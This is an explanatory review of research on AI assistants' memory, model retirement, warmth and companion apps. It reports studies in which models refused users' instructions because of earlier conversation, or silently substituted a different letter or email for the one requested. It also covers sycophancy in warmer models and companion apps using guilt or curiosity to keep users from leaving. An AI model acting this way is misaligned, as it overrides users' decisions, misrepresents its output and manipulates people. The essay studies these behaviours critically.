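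An assistant whose memory contains only "holds large payments" can't distinguish these cases. *Jarvis* (2026) proposes a voice assistant that stores lasting facts separately from the conditions of a particular task. Saying "only sixty dollars tonight" changes tonight's limit, but the saved usual limit of forty dollars stays the same until the user explicitly corrects it. *Voice Agents* (2026) recommends that each memory record whom it concerns, where it came from, when it applied and how it has changed. It also warns that a correction has to reach decisions that are still pending. If the bookkeeper corrects a supplier's bank details on Wednesday, a payment already waiting in Friday's queue may still use the old ones.

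Some memory systems tend to keep old entries. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) told the AI models it tested to remove an earlier entry only if a new message directly contradicted it. The paper says this instruction deliberately mirrors released systems, but acknowledges that it also made old entries likely to pile up in the test. People rarely contradict an old description of themselves so directly. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a user of a companion chatbot complained, "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded."

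### When past conversations override a new instruction

Yang uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant lets its accumulated picture of a user override the user's current instruction without the user's authorisation. The paper studies these cases through public reports, tests of AI models and an experiment with people.

Yang searched online forums and app reviews for accounts of assistants that resisted requests or brought up earlier conversations, and kept 118. In one, a user asked for one more image prompt, calling it a final attempt. The assistant listed the images the user had tried that day, pointed out several earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused. Because Yang searched for these accounts, they show that people encounter this behaviour, but not how often. Some of the 118 also describe other things, such as the programmer's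 self-imposed rule.

In the model tests, six AI models each discussed a dismissed employee, Alex, with a simulated executive over ten rounds. The executive stood by the dismissal, wavered or came to regret it, and then asked for a letter that went against the conversation. The letter offered Alex the job back if the executive had stood by the dismissal or wavered, and announced a search for someone else if the executive had come to regret it.

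The models wrote the letter in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 always wrote it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4 of 45 runs and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider. Five of the models also received the same requests with no earlier conversation, and they wrote all 130 letters. So the refusals seem to have been caused by the earlier conversation rather than by a fixed view about rehiring people.

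Of the 197 letters, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, mostly apologetic or softer wording. This is weaker evidence, because the test without a history counted only whether the models wrote a letter. They might soften such a letter even without a history.

In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation not to take a company public and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 responses, 9 carried out that decision. In 45, the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that announced a pause or delay instead. GPT-5.4 wrote the altered email in 13 of its 15 runs. Its successor had never refused a letter about Alex, but a model that always writes something may still not write what the user decided.

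The executive gave no reason for changing course, and a good human assistant might have asked for one too. But altering the letter changes the executive's decision instead of leaving it with them, as asking would. Yang's tests used single long conversations, so they don't show whether memories carried between sessions have the same effect.

### What people did with the altered letter

Yang then tested how people respond, with 360 participants in the United States. Each managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. The lead investor then withdrew $6,000. All the participants chose to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had written all the assistant's responses in advance and randomly assigned each participant to one of six.

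| What the assistant did | People | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing | Afterwards wanted to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 60 | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the person's own main reason for investing | 62 | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Questioned it without citing anything specific from earlier | 60 | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
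| Asked whether the person wanted its view first | 61 | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% | 57.4% |
| Openly resisted, citing their earlier work together | 57 | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% | 59.6% |
| Wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead | 60 | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% | 70.0% |

The suspension letter kept the investment pending, and nothing marked it as different from what people had requested. Of those who received it, 87% sent a letter, compared with 88% of those whose assistant complied, so completion rates alone would have made the substitution look harmless.

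Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend, and 11 said they still wanted to cancel. The assistant did not necessarily trick those 11, because people also sent letters that didn't match their wishes when it complied. In that group, 53 of the 60 people sent the cancellation and 26 of the 60 then said they would rather suspend, so at least 19 must have done both. The money was imaginary, so many people may not have felt strongly either way. The fall in cancellations from 88.3% to 11.7% is much better evidence that changing the letter changed what people did.

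People barely noticed any pressure when the assistant changed the letter. On a seven-point scale, they rated how much it had questioned their decision at 2.57, compared with 2.52 when it complied and between 4.02 and 5.00 in the other four groups. Open resistance is easy to notice because it interrupts the task, and people have to respond before they get a letter. An altered letter arrives when they expect it and looks like the one they asked for, so they only find the change if they compare its meaning with their request. The bookkeeper had the same difficulty when the assistant corrected the wrong invoice and its reply looked fine.

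The ratings don't show whether people overlooked the substitution or noticed and accepted it, because Yang asked what they had wanted only after they had acted. The task also made the letter unusually hard to correct, since participants couldn't edit it themselves. If they asked for a change of tone, they got a tidier suspension letter, and they got a cancellation only if they objected to the letter's substance. Yang excluded another 125 people who took part during a platform fault, many of whom had finished suspiciously fast, but including them made little difference to the result.

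The experiment gives little reason to think that appealing to shared history is especially persuasive. Questioning the decision had similar effects whether or not the person's own earlier reason was cited, and the difference could be due to chance. Even asking permission to give an opinion reduced the number of people who sent a letter. That may have helped people with second thoughts, but it also delayed those who had made up their minds. Yang recommends saving such checks for decisions with high enough stakes and, when a document departs materially from the user's request, saying so outside the document. For the bookkeeper, this could be a line above the letter: "You asked me to cancel the contract. This letter suspends it."

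### When the system changes and the user hasn't

An update can also stop a user's old habit from working. In Claude's older memory system, deleting a conversation removed it from the summary that Claude kept. In the newer system, memories from a deleted conversation stay until the user deletes them separately. Someone who used to tidy up by deleting old conversations may now leave information behind without realising it.

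The best-documented case of a withdrawn system is GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it for most users when launching GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it within days after protests under the hashtag #keep4o, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 13% described depending on the model for work, 27% described attachment to it, and 6.3% both. Some people had spent a long time learning its quirks and building ways of working around them. A creative professional who called it a business partner wrote that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business".

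*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers eight months of the protest and 61,846 posts. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 11% mentioned personalised support or a history of working together. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similarly mixed reactions in Japanese and English, from grief over a lost companion to complaints that the new version contradicted itself.

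Users had also lost some predictability before the model was gone. In September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, about 21% objected to this kind of interference with the model's behaviour. It is harder to adjust to a model that changes under the same name than to a new model with a new name.

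Users' loss of choice was a separate complaint. In Lai's sample, 28% of posts that mentioned it also used the language of users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts. This is only an association, but it suggests that a better replacement wouldn't have satisfied everyone.

These studies describe people who wanted the model back and said so publicly. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who quickly rewrote their instructions had little reason to post. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini and has so far reported reliability checks only for the reasons people gave, using a sample of 200. When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could still be many people, and the figure doesn't show how much they depended on it.

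### What notice, version choice and export can preserve

Notice gives people time to finish work and test a replacement. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using it in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose) until 3 April. Existing conversations moved to newer models, so users kept the text but had to continue with a different system.

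Letting people choose an older version preserves the system's behaviour, at least for a while. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says organisations on these plans can turn on some older models for a limited transition period. Software developers can sometimes use a dated snapshot of a model, which stays fixed. But Wu notes that the latest snapshot of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, and that OpenAI hasn't released one of the later version that people used in ChatGPT. Snapshots therefore don't help people whose working methods depend on that later version.

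Exporting memory preserves facts and instructions. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* suggests asking the old assistant to list everything it has stored, then pasting the list into Claude. Anthropic calls the import experimental and warns that Claude may not take in everything, particularly personal details unrelated to work. The suggested request includes a question about whether the list is complete, but this is a weak check because the assistant that wrote the list also answers the question.

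No export would include what the bookkeeper has learned about the assistant's mistakes. She knows to check handwritten delivery notes, but a new version might read those well and start mistaking credit notes for bills. Advance notice of a change helps her most if both versions are available for a while. She could then run last month's invoices through each, compare the results, and change what she checks before the old version is gone.

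## Friendliness and attachment in working relationships

One argument against friendly interfaces is that small talk, sympathy and other social behaviour make people trust a system more without making it more reliable, so their trust becomes less well calibrated. For example, a bookkeeper can use what she knows about her automated assistant's mistakes to decide which invoices to check. Its friendly manner doesn't help her decide, because it can thank her warmly for a correction and still misread the next invoice in the same way.

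Both premises need testing, and the conclusion also depends on how much people trust the assistant to begin with. Suppose the assistant gets 95% of invoices right, but the bookkeeper treats it as if it got only 80% right. If a friendlier manner leads her to treat it as 90% reliable, her trust moves closer to its actual accuracy. But this improvement is luck, because the assistant is equally friendly about printed and handwritten invoices, even if it reads one kind less accurately.

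### Do people apply social rules to computers?

In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass claimed that people automatically treat computers as they treat each other, a theory known as "computers are social actors". They argued that human brains evolved when only living things showed rich social behaviour, so people respond socially to anything that gives similar cues, however much they know about computers. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of animated advisers, lists early findings of this kind, including that people preferred computers that flattered them and cooperated more with a computer on their own "team".

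Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated a 1994 experiment that helped found the theory. People learned facts about American culture from a computer and took a test, after which the computer displayed praise for its own teaching. They then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. If people are polite to computers, they should give higher ratings on the same machine. In the original, with ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. In the repeat, with 132 people, it was 5.7 on both.

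Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. If so, they will eventually stop responding this way to chatbots too. Alternatively, people today may assume that all computers are connected, and so may have been polite on both machines. Both groups gave ratings about as generous as those of the polite group in the original study, which fits this second explanation, but comparing ratings made almost thirty years apart is risky.

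The experiment also used a computer that never called itself "I" or used anyone's name, so it is a strict test of the claim that people respond socially to any computer, but a poor guide to how they respond to assistants that chat. *One size fits all?* gives another reason for doubt, because people didn't show robots the same consideration they showed humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots.

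*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a less sweeping version of the theory, in which people may develop social habits specific to machines as they gain experience with them. The bookkeeper might say "please" to her assistant and still feel free to close it in the middle of a sentence. On this view, friendliness can affect people even when they don't mistake the system for a person.

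### The FitTrack experiment

Bickmore and Picard tested the effects of friendliness over a month of use. Their exercise program, FitTrack, had an animated adviser called Laura, who talked with users for five to ten minutes a day. Laura spoke aloud, and users answered mostly by choosing from menus. Of the 101 people who started, about a third used the program without Laura. The rest had one of two versions of her, both of which followed up on exercise goals and suggested ways around obstacles.

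In *Establishing the computer–patient working alliance in automated health behavior change interventions*, Bickmore, Gruber and Picard (2005) compared a friendly version of Laura with a plain one. The friendly version also chatted about everyday matters, sympathised when people felt unwell, joked, used first names and referred to earlier conversations. It appeared closer on the screen and gestured more. The comparison is based on 60 people, with 33 in the friendly group and 27 in the plain group after the first week.

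| | Plain Laura | Friendly Laura | Reported one-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond, day 7 (out of 7) | 4.30 | 4.51 | 0.04 |
| Bond, day 27 | 4.33 | 4.64 | 0.01 |
| Agreement on tasks, day 27 | 5.11 | 5.21 | 0.28 |
| Agreement on goals, day 27 | 4.86 | 4.86 | 0.42 |
| Liking for Laura, day 30 (out of 7) | 4.61 | 5.21 | 0.02 |
| Wish to continue with Laura, day 30 (out of 4) | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.01 |
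| Chose "Take care Laura, I'll miss you" over a brief goodbye | 35% | 69% | 0.004 |
| Steps per day, days 22–30 | 10,435 | 9,523 | Not significant |

The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if friendliness had no effect. Bickmore and Picard used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the direction they predicted. Two-tailed tests count differences in both directions, which would double these *p* values. The *p* value for the bond would then be about 0.03 on day 27, still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but about 0.08 on day 7. For the wish to continue, it would be below the threshold on day 30 but not at the follow-up two weeks later.

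A one-tailed test for improvement also can't detect harm. If small talk had distracted people from exercising, the test would have shown no effect. The friendly group walked about 900 fewer steps a day at the end, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The reported bond result also doesn't match the paper's own figures. The published averages and spreads for day 27 give a *t* statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 1.2, but the paper reports 2.26. A *t* of 1.2 would give a one-tailed *p* of about 0.11. A misprint or an adjustment that Bickmore and Picard didn't describe might explain the discrepancy, but it makes the bond score weaker evidence than the choice of farewell, for which the published figures are consistent.

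Bickmore and Picard conclude that people respected, liked and trusted the friendly Laura more. The answers to individual questions support "liked" and "respected" better than "trusted". On day 27, the friendly group agreed more strongly that they and Laura respected each other, and that she liked them. The difference in mutual trust was borderline (*p* = 0.05, two-tailed). The groups didn't differ reliably on either day in their confidence in Laura's ability to help, which is the measure closest to the trust that matters for calibration.

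People with the friendlier Laura also didn't exercise more. But the groups were too small to rule out an effect. The figures for the last stage of the program are compatible with the friendly Laura adding or removing more than one active day a week. Bickmore and Picard suggest that a stronger bond may not change behaviour unless people also agree more on tasks and goals, which would take more negotiation than Laura's scripts allowed. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't vary how much negotiation was possible.

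### Longer trials with current chatbots

Laura worked from scripts, whereas a language model can respond to anything a user tells it. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team, which included Pattie Maes, who had argued for software agents in 1997, randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

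The first version of the paper reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, after adjusting for how long people used it. This adjustment is a problem because voice increased how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who talks for six minutes by text may be keener on the chatbot than someone who talks that long by voice, so matching people on time compares different kinds of people. The revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

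People in the trial who talked to the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for how they had started. But they chose how long to talk, so a bad month might have caused both the loneliness and the talking. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT helped or harmed people overall.

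Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, made five versions of one language model, from cold and formal to very warm, for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They added or subtracted different amounts of a steering vector, a set of numbers that changes a model's internal calculations to push its replies towards a trait, in this case friendliness. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user as a friend might.

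In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. Kirk and colleagues also randomly varied whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could use earlier conversations.

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
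|---|---|
| How engaging (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How helpful | +0.2 (no reliable difference) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Self-reported reliance | +2.7 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 (no reliable difference) |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 (no reliable difference) |

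The second and fifth rows matter most for the argument about calibration. People didn't find the warm versions more helpful, yet they reported relying on them more. That fits the first premise, but the effect is small and the measure is loose. "Reliance" combined acting on the AI's advice and using its information with wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, which is closer to attachment. Kirk and colleagues also didn't measure whether the advice was right.

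The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the model's warmth did. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher for reliance than those who discussed politics, a difference about three times the effect of warmth. A bookkeeper who tells a stiff assistant about her quarrel with the firm's owner may come to rely on it more than a colleague who discusses only invoices with a warm one.

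The appeal of warmth faded over the month. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. People also became sadder about parting with the model over that month, mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose it. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

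That estimate needs some caution because it comes from sorting people by their individual trends and from a one-sided test. "Wanting" here also includes sadness when conversations ended, which people can feel at the end of a pleasant evening class. Participants also followed a set schedule, so those who would otherwise have stopped using the model after a week kept coming back. The result on wellbeing is firmer. The uncertainty range for emotional health runs from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, so unlike FitTrack's result on exercise, it rules out effects of any practical size over the four weeks.

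Liking and attachment peaked when models were moderately warm and fell at the highest warmth setting. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that models were getting warmer, with the typical 2025 model a little below this peak.

Warmth also gave people a wrong idea of how the system worked. Among people whose model had no access to earlier conversations, those with a warm version rated its personalisation 13 points higher. A friendly assistant could therefore lead the bookkeeper to believe that it remembers the printing firm's arrangement when it has stored nothing. This error in her mental model could cost the firm a payment even if her overall trust in the assistant were about right.

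Companion apps are friendlier still. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion Replika or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the perceived effect on relationships. The Replika group wanted company and support more than the word-game group did on days 7 and 14, but not at the end. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

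People who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. But they didn't score higher on a separate scale of social health, so they may have been more enthusiastic about Replika in general. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through less contact with other people. The causation could also run the other way, since people with little company have more reason to seek out a companion.

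### Does friendliness leave reliability unchanged?

FitTrack's friendliness probably didn't affect its advice, because a scripted joke doesn't alter the advice that follows it. With language models, the same training can change both a model's manner and its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, trained five models to reply more warmly and then tested them on questions where errors matter, such as medical ones. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad.

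If this holds for released assistants, the second premise is false, but the argument is stronger, because trust could rise while reliability falls. It needn't hold for all of them, because developers can also train for accuracy, or add a friendly greeting to a separate program that checks invoices.

Flattery is the clearest case of an AI's manner making its answers worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one of them, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Some participants probably were right, but the flattering AI would have told them so even if they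 weren't.

Flattery is worse for calibrating trust than ordinary friendliness, because it is most persuasive when the user is wrong. Suppose a bookkeeper is sure she has paid a courier's bill, but the assistant's records show she hasn't. A flattering assistant would agree with her, and its agreement would look like an independent check, whereas a friendly one could be just as pleasant while showing her the unpaid bill.

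Developers commonly train models on what people prefer in single conversations, when warm versions have their greatest advantage. Kirk and colleagues therefore expect developers who train this way to overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking model after a month.

### Discouraging people from leaving

Some companion apps use people's attachment to keep them in the conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six apps respond to a goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times with each app and classified the replies.

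Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies tried to keep the user from leaving. Some implied that the user was leaving too soon, others hinted at something the user would miss, and others described physically stopping them. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for users' wellbeing, sent no such replies, so a companion can be friendly without this behaviour. Because the users were simulated and the conversations short, these figures show what the apps send but not how often real people receive it.

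De Freitas and colleagues tested how an AI companion's reply to a goodbye affects people. They had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and an "End Conversation" button appeared.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed |
|---|---|
| A plain, kind farewell | 16 seconds |
| Claiming to need the user | 42 seconds |
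| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds |
| Wanting to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds |

The "one more thing" message worked mainly through curiosity, while anger led people to write more messages under all five tactics. Expecting to enjoy the conversation did not explain why people stayed. In 250 of the conversations where people had written back, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely. One person whom the chatbot had "grabbed" offered to talk again after eight that evening. So at least some people still apply social rules to a machine that talks like a person, even if they no longer do so with a plain desktop computer.

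A minute and a half is a short time, and the participants were told to say goodbye, so they may have had nowhere else to be. But someone who meant to go to bed is giving up time they had planned to spend differently. This is a small loss of control, because the person is trying to stop and the system makes it harder. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers even if it keeps people in conversations longer.

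### When warmth serves the user

The best argument for warmth is that it may help people keep working toward goals that take months, instead of giving up. Bickmore and colleagues cite research linking doctors' good communication to patients following their treatment more closely and giving more detailed medical histories. Bickmore and Picard report that children who feel close to their teachers and classmates engage more in class, and that in at least one experiment, friends worked longer on a shared task than other pairs and remembered more of it.

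All of this evidence concerns relationships between people, and most of it is only correlational. FitTrack tested the idea with a machine and found little support for it. People who used the friendly Laura wanted to continue with her, but they didn't drop out of the program less often than others did.

Having an adviser at all may have mattered more than having a friendly one. Among the roughly 45 people who had exercised least at the start, those with either version of Laura were active on 5.7 days a week in the final stage, compared with 3.4 for those without her. Bickmore and Picard picked out this group only after the study had begun, so the result needs repeating. In interviews, people said they exercised partly because they knew Laura would ask. One person who felt bad about telling her "no" had the plain version. A reminder phrased as a direct question may therefore produce much of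 the effect that designers credit to small talk.

Warmth might also make it easier to admit things. Some FitTrack users preferred Laura to a human trainer because they would feel less guilty about letting her down. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm versions made people slightly more comfortable sharing personal information, by 2.5 points out of 100. But the average across all versions was 68, so people seem to find it easy to confide even in versions that are not warm. In an office, this comfort is useful if the bookkeeper tells the assistant about a payment she got wrong, but it is a risk if she mentions a colleague's illness.

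Comfort can also be worth having for its own sake. People felt 2.5 points better right after talking to a warm version than to a cold one. This advantage shrank over the month and didn't lead to better emotional health, but people don't expect a cheerful colleague to provide that either.

Researchers can tell whether warmth serves the user's goal or only continued use by measuring the two separately. If a friendlier exercise adviser leads to more walking, the warmth is helping the user. In FitTrack, users' wish to continue rose but their walking didn't, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the wish for future companionship rose without any gain in wellbeing. Both results show that a company can't take people's wish to come back as proof that it is helping them, though neither shows that anyone meant to exploit the users.

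How a system handles the end of the work is another good test. Bickmore and Picard considered having Laura gradually reduce her contact with users, because users' exercise fell sharply once the program stopped, and most sharply in the friendly group. But they added that people might have no reason to stop using such a cheap system. That is reasonable if the daily question keeps someone walking, but it would be much less so for a companion whose users had stopped enjoying it.

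### Rules on human-like services

Governments have started to regulate services that act like companions, mostly by requiring notices.

| | What the interface has to do |
|---|---|
| China, in force since July 2026 | The December 2025 draft required reminders that the user is dealing with AI, a prompt to pause after two hours of continuous use, and an easy exit from emotional companions, which must not obstruct it |
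| California, in force since January 2026 | Tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled; remind known minors of this at least every three hours, and suggest a break |
| New York, in force since November 2025 | Tell all users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation |

California and New York also require companies to have procedures for users who express thoughts of suicide.

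Notices protect people who might mistake a chatbot for a person. They are less suited to preventing attachment, because the participants in these trials knew they were talking to an AI and grew attached anyway. Timed reminders would also miss most ordinary use. In Fang and colleagues' trial, even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, so a three-hour reminder would probably never have appeared. The Chinese draft's rule on leaving more closely addresses the problem De Freitas and colleagues found, since it applies when someone tries to leave.

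Both American laws exempt software that businesses use only for purposes such as productivity. Neither law would therefore cover the bookkeeper's assistant, even if it answered her goodbye by asking whether she was leaving already.
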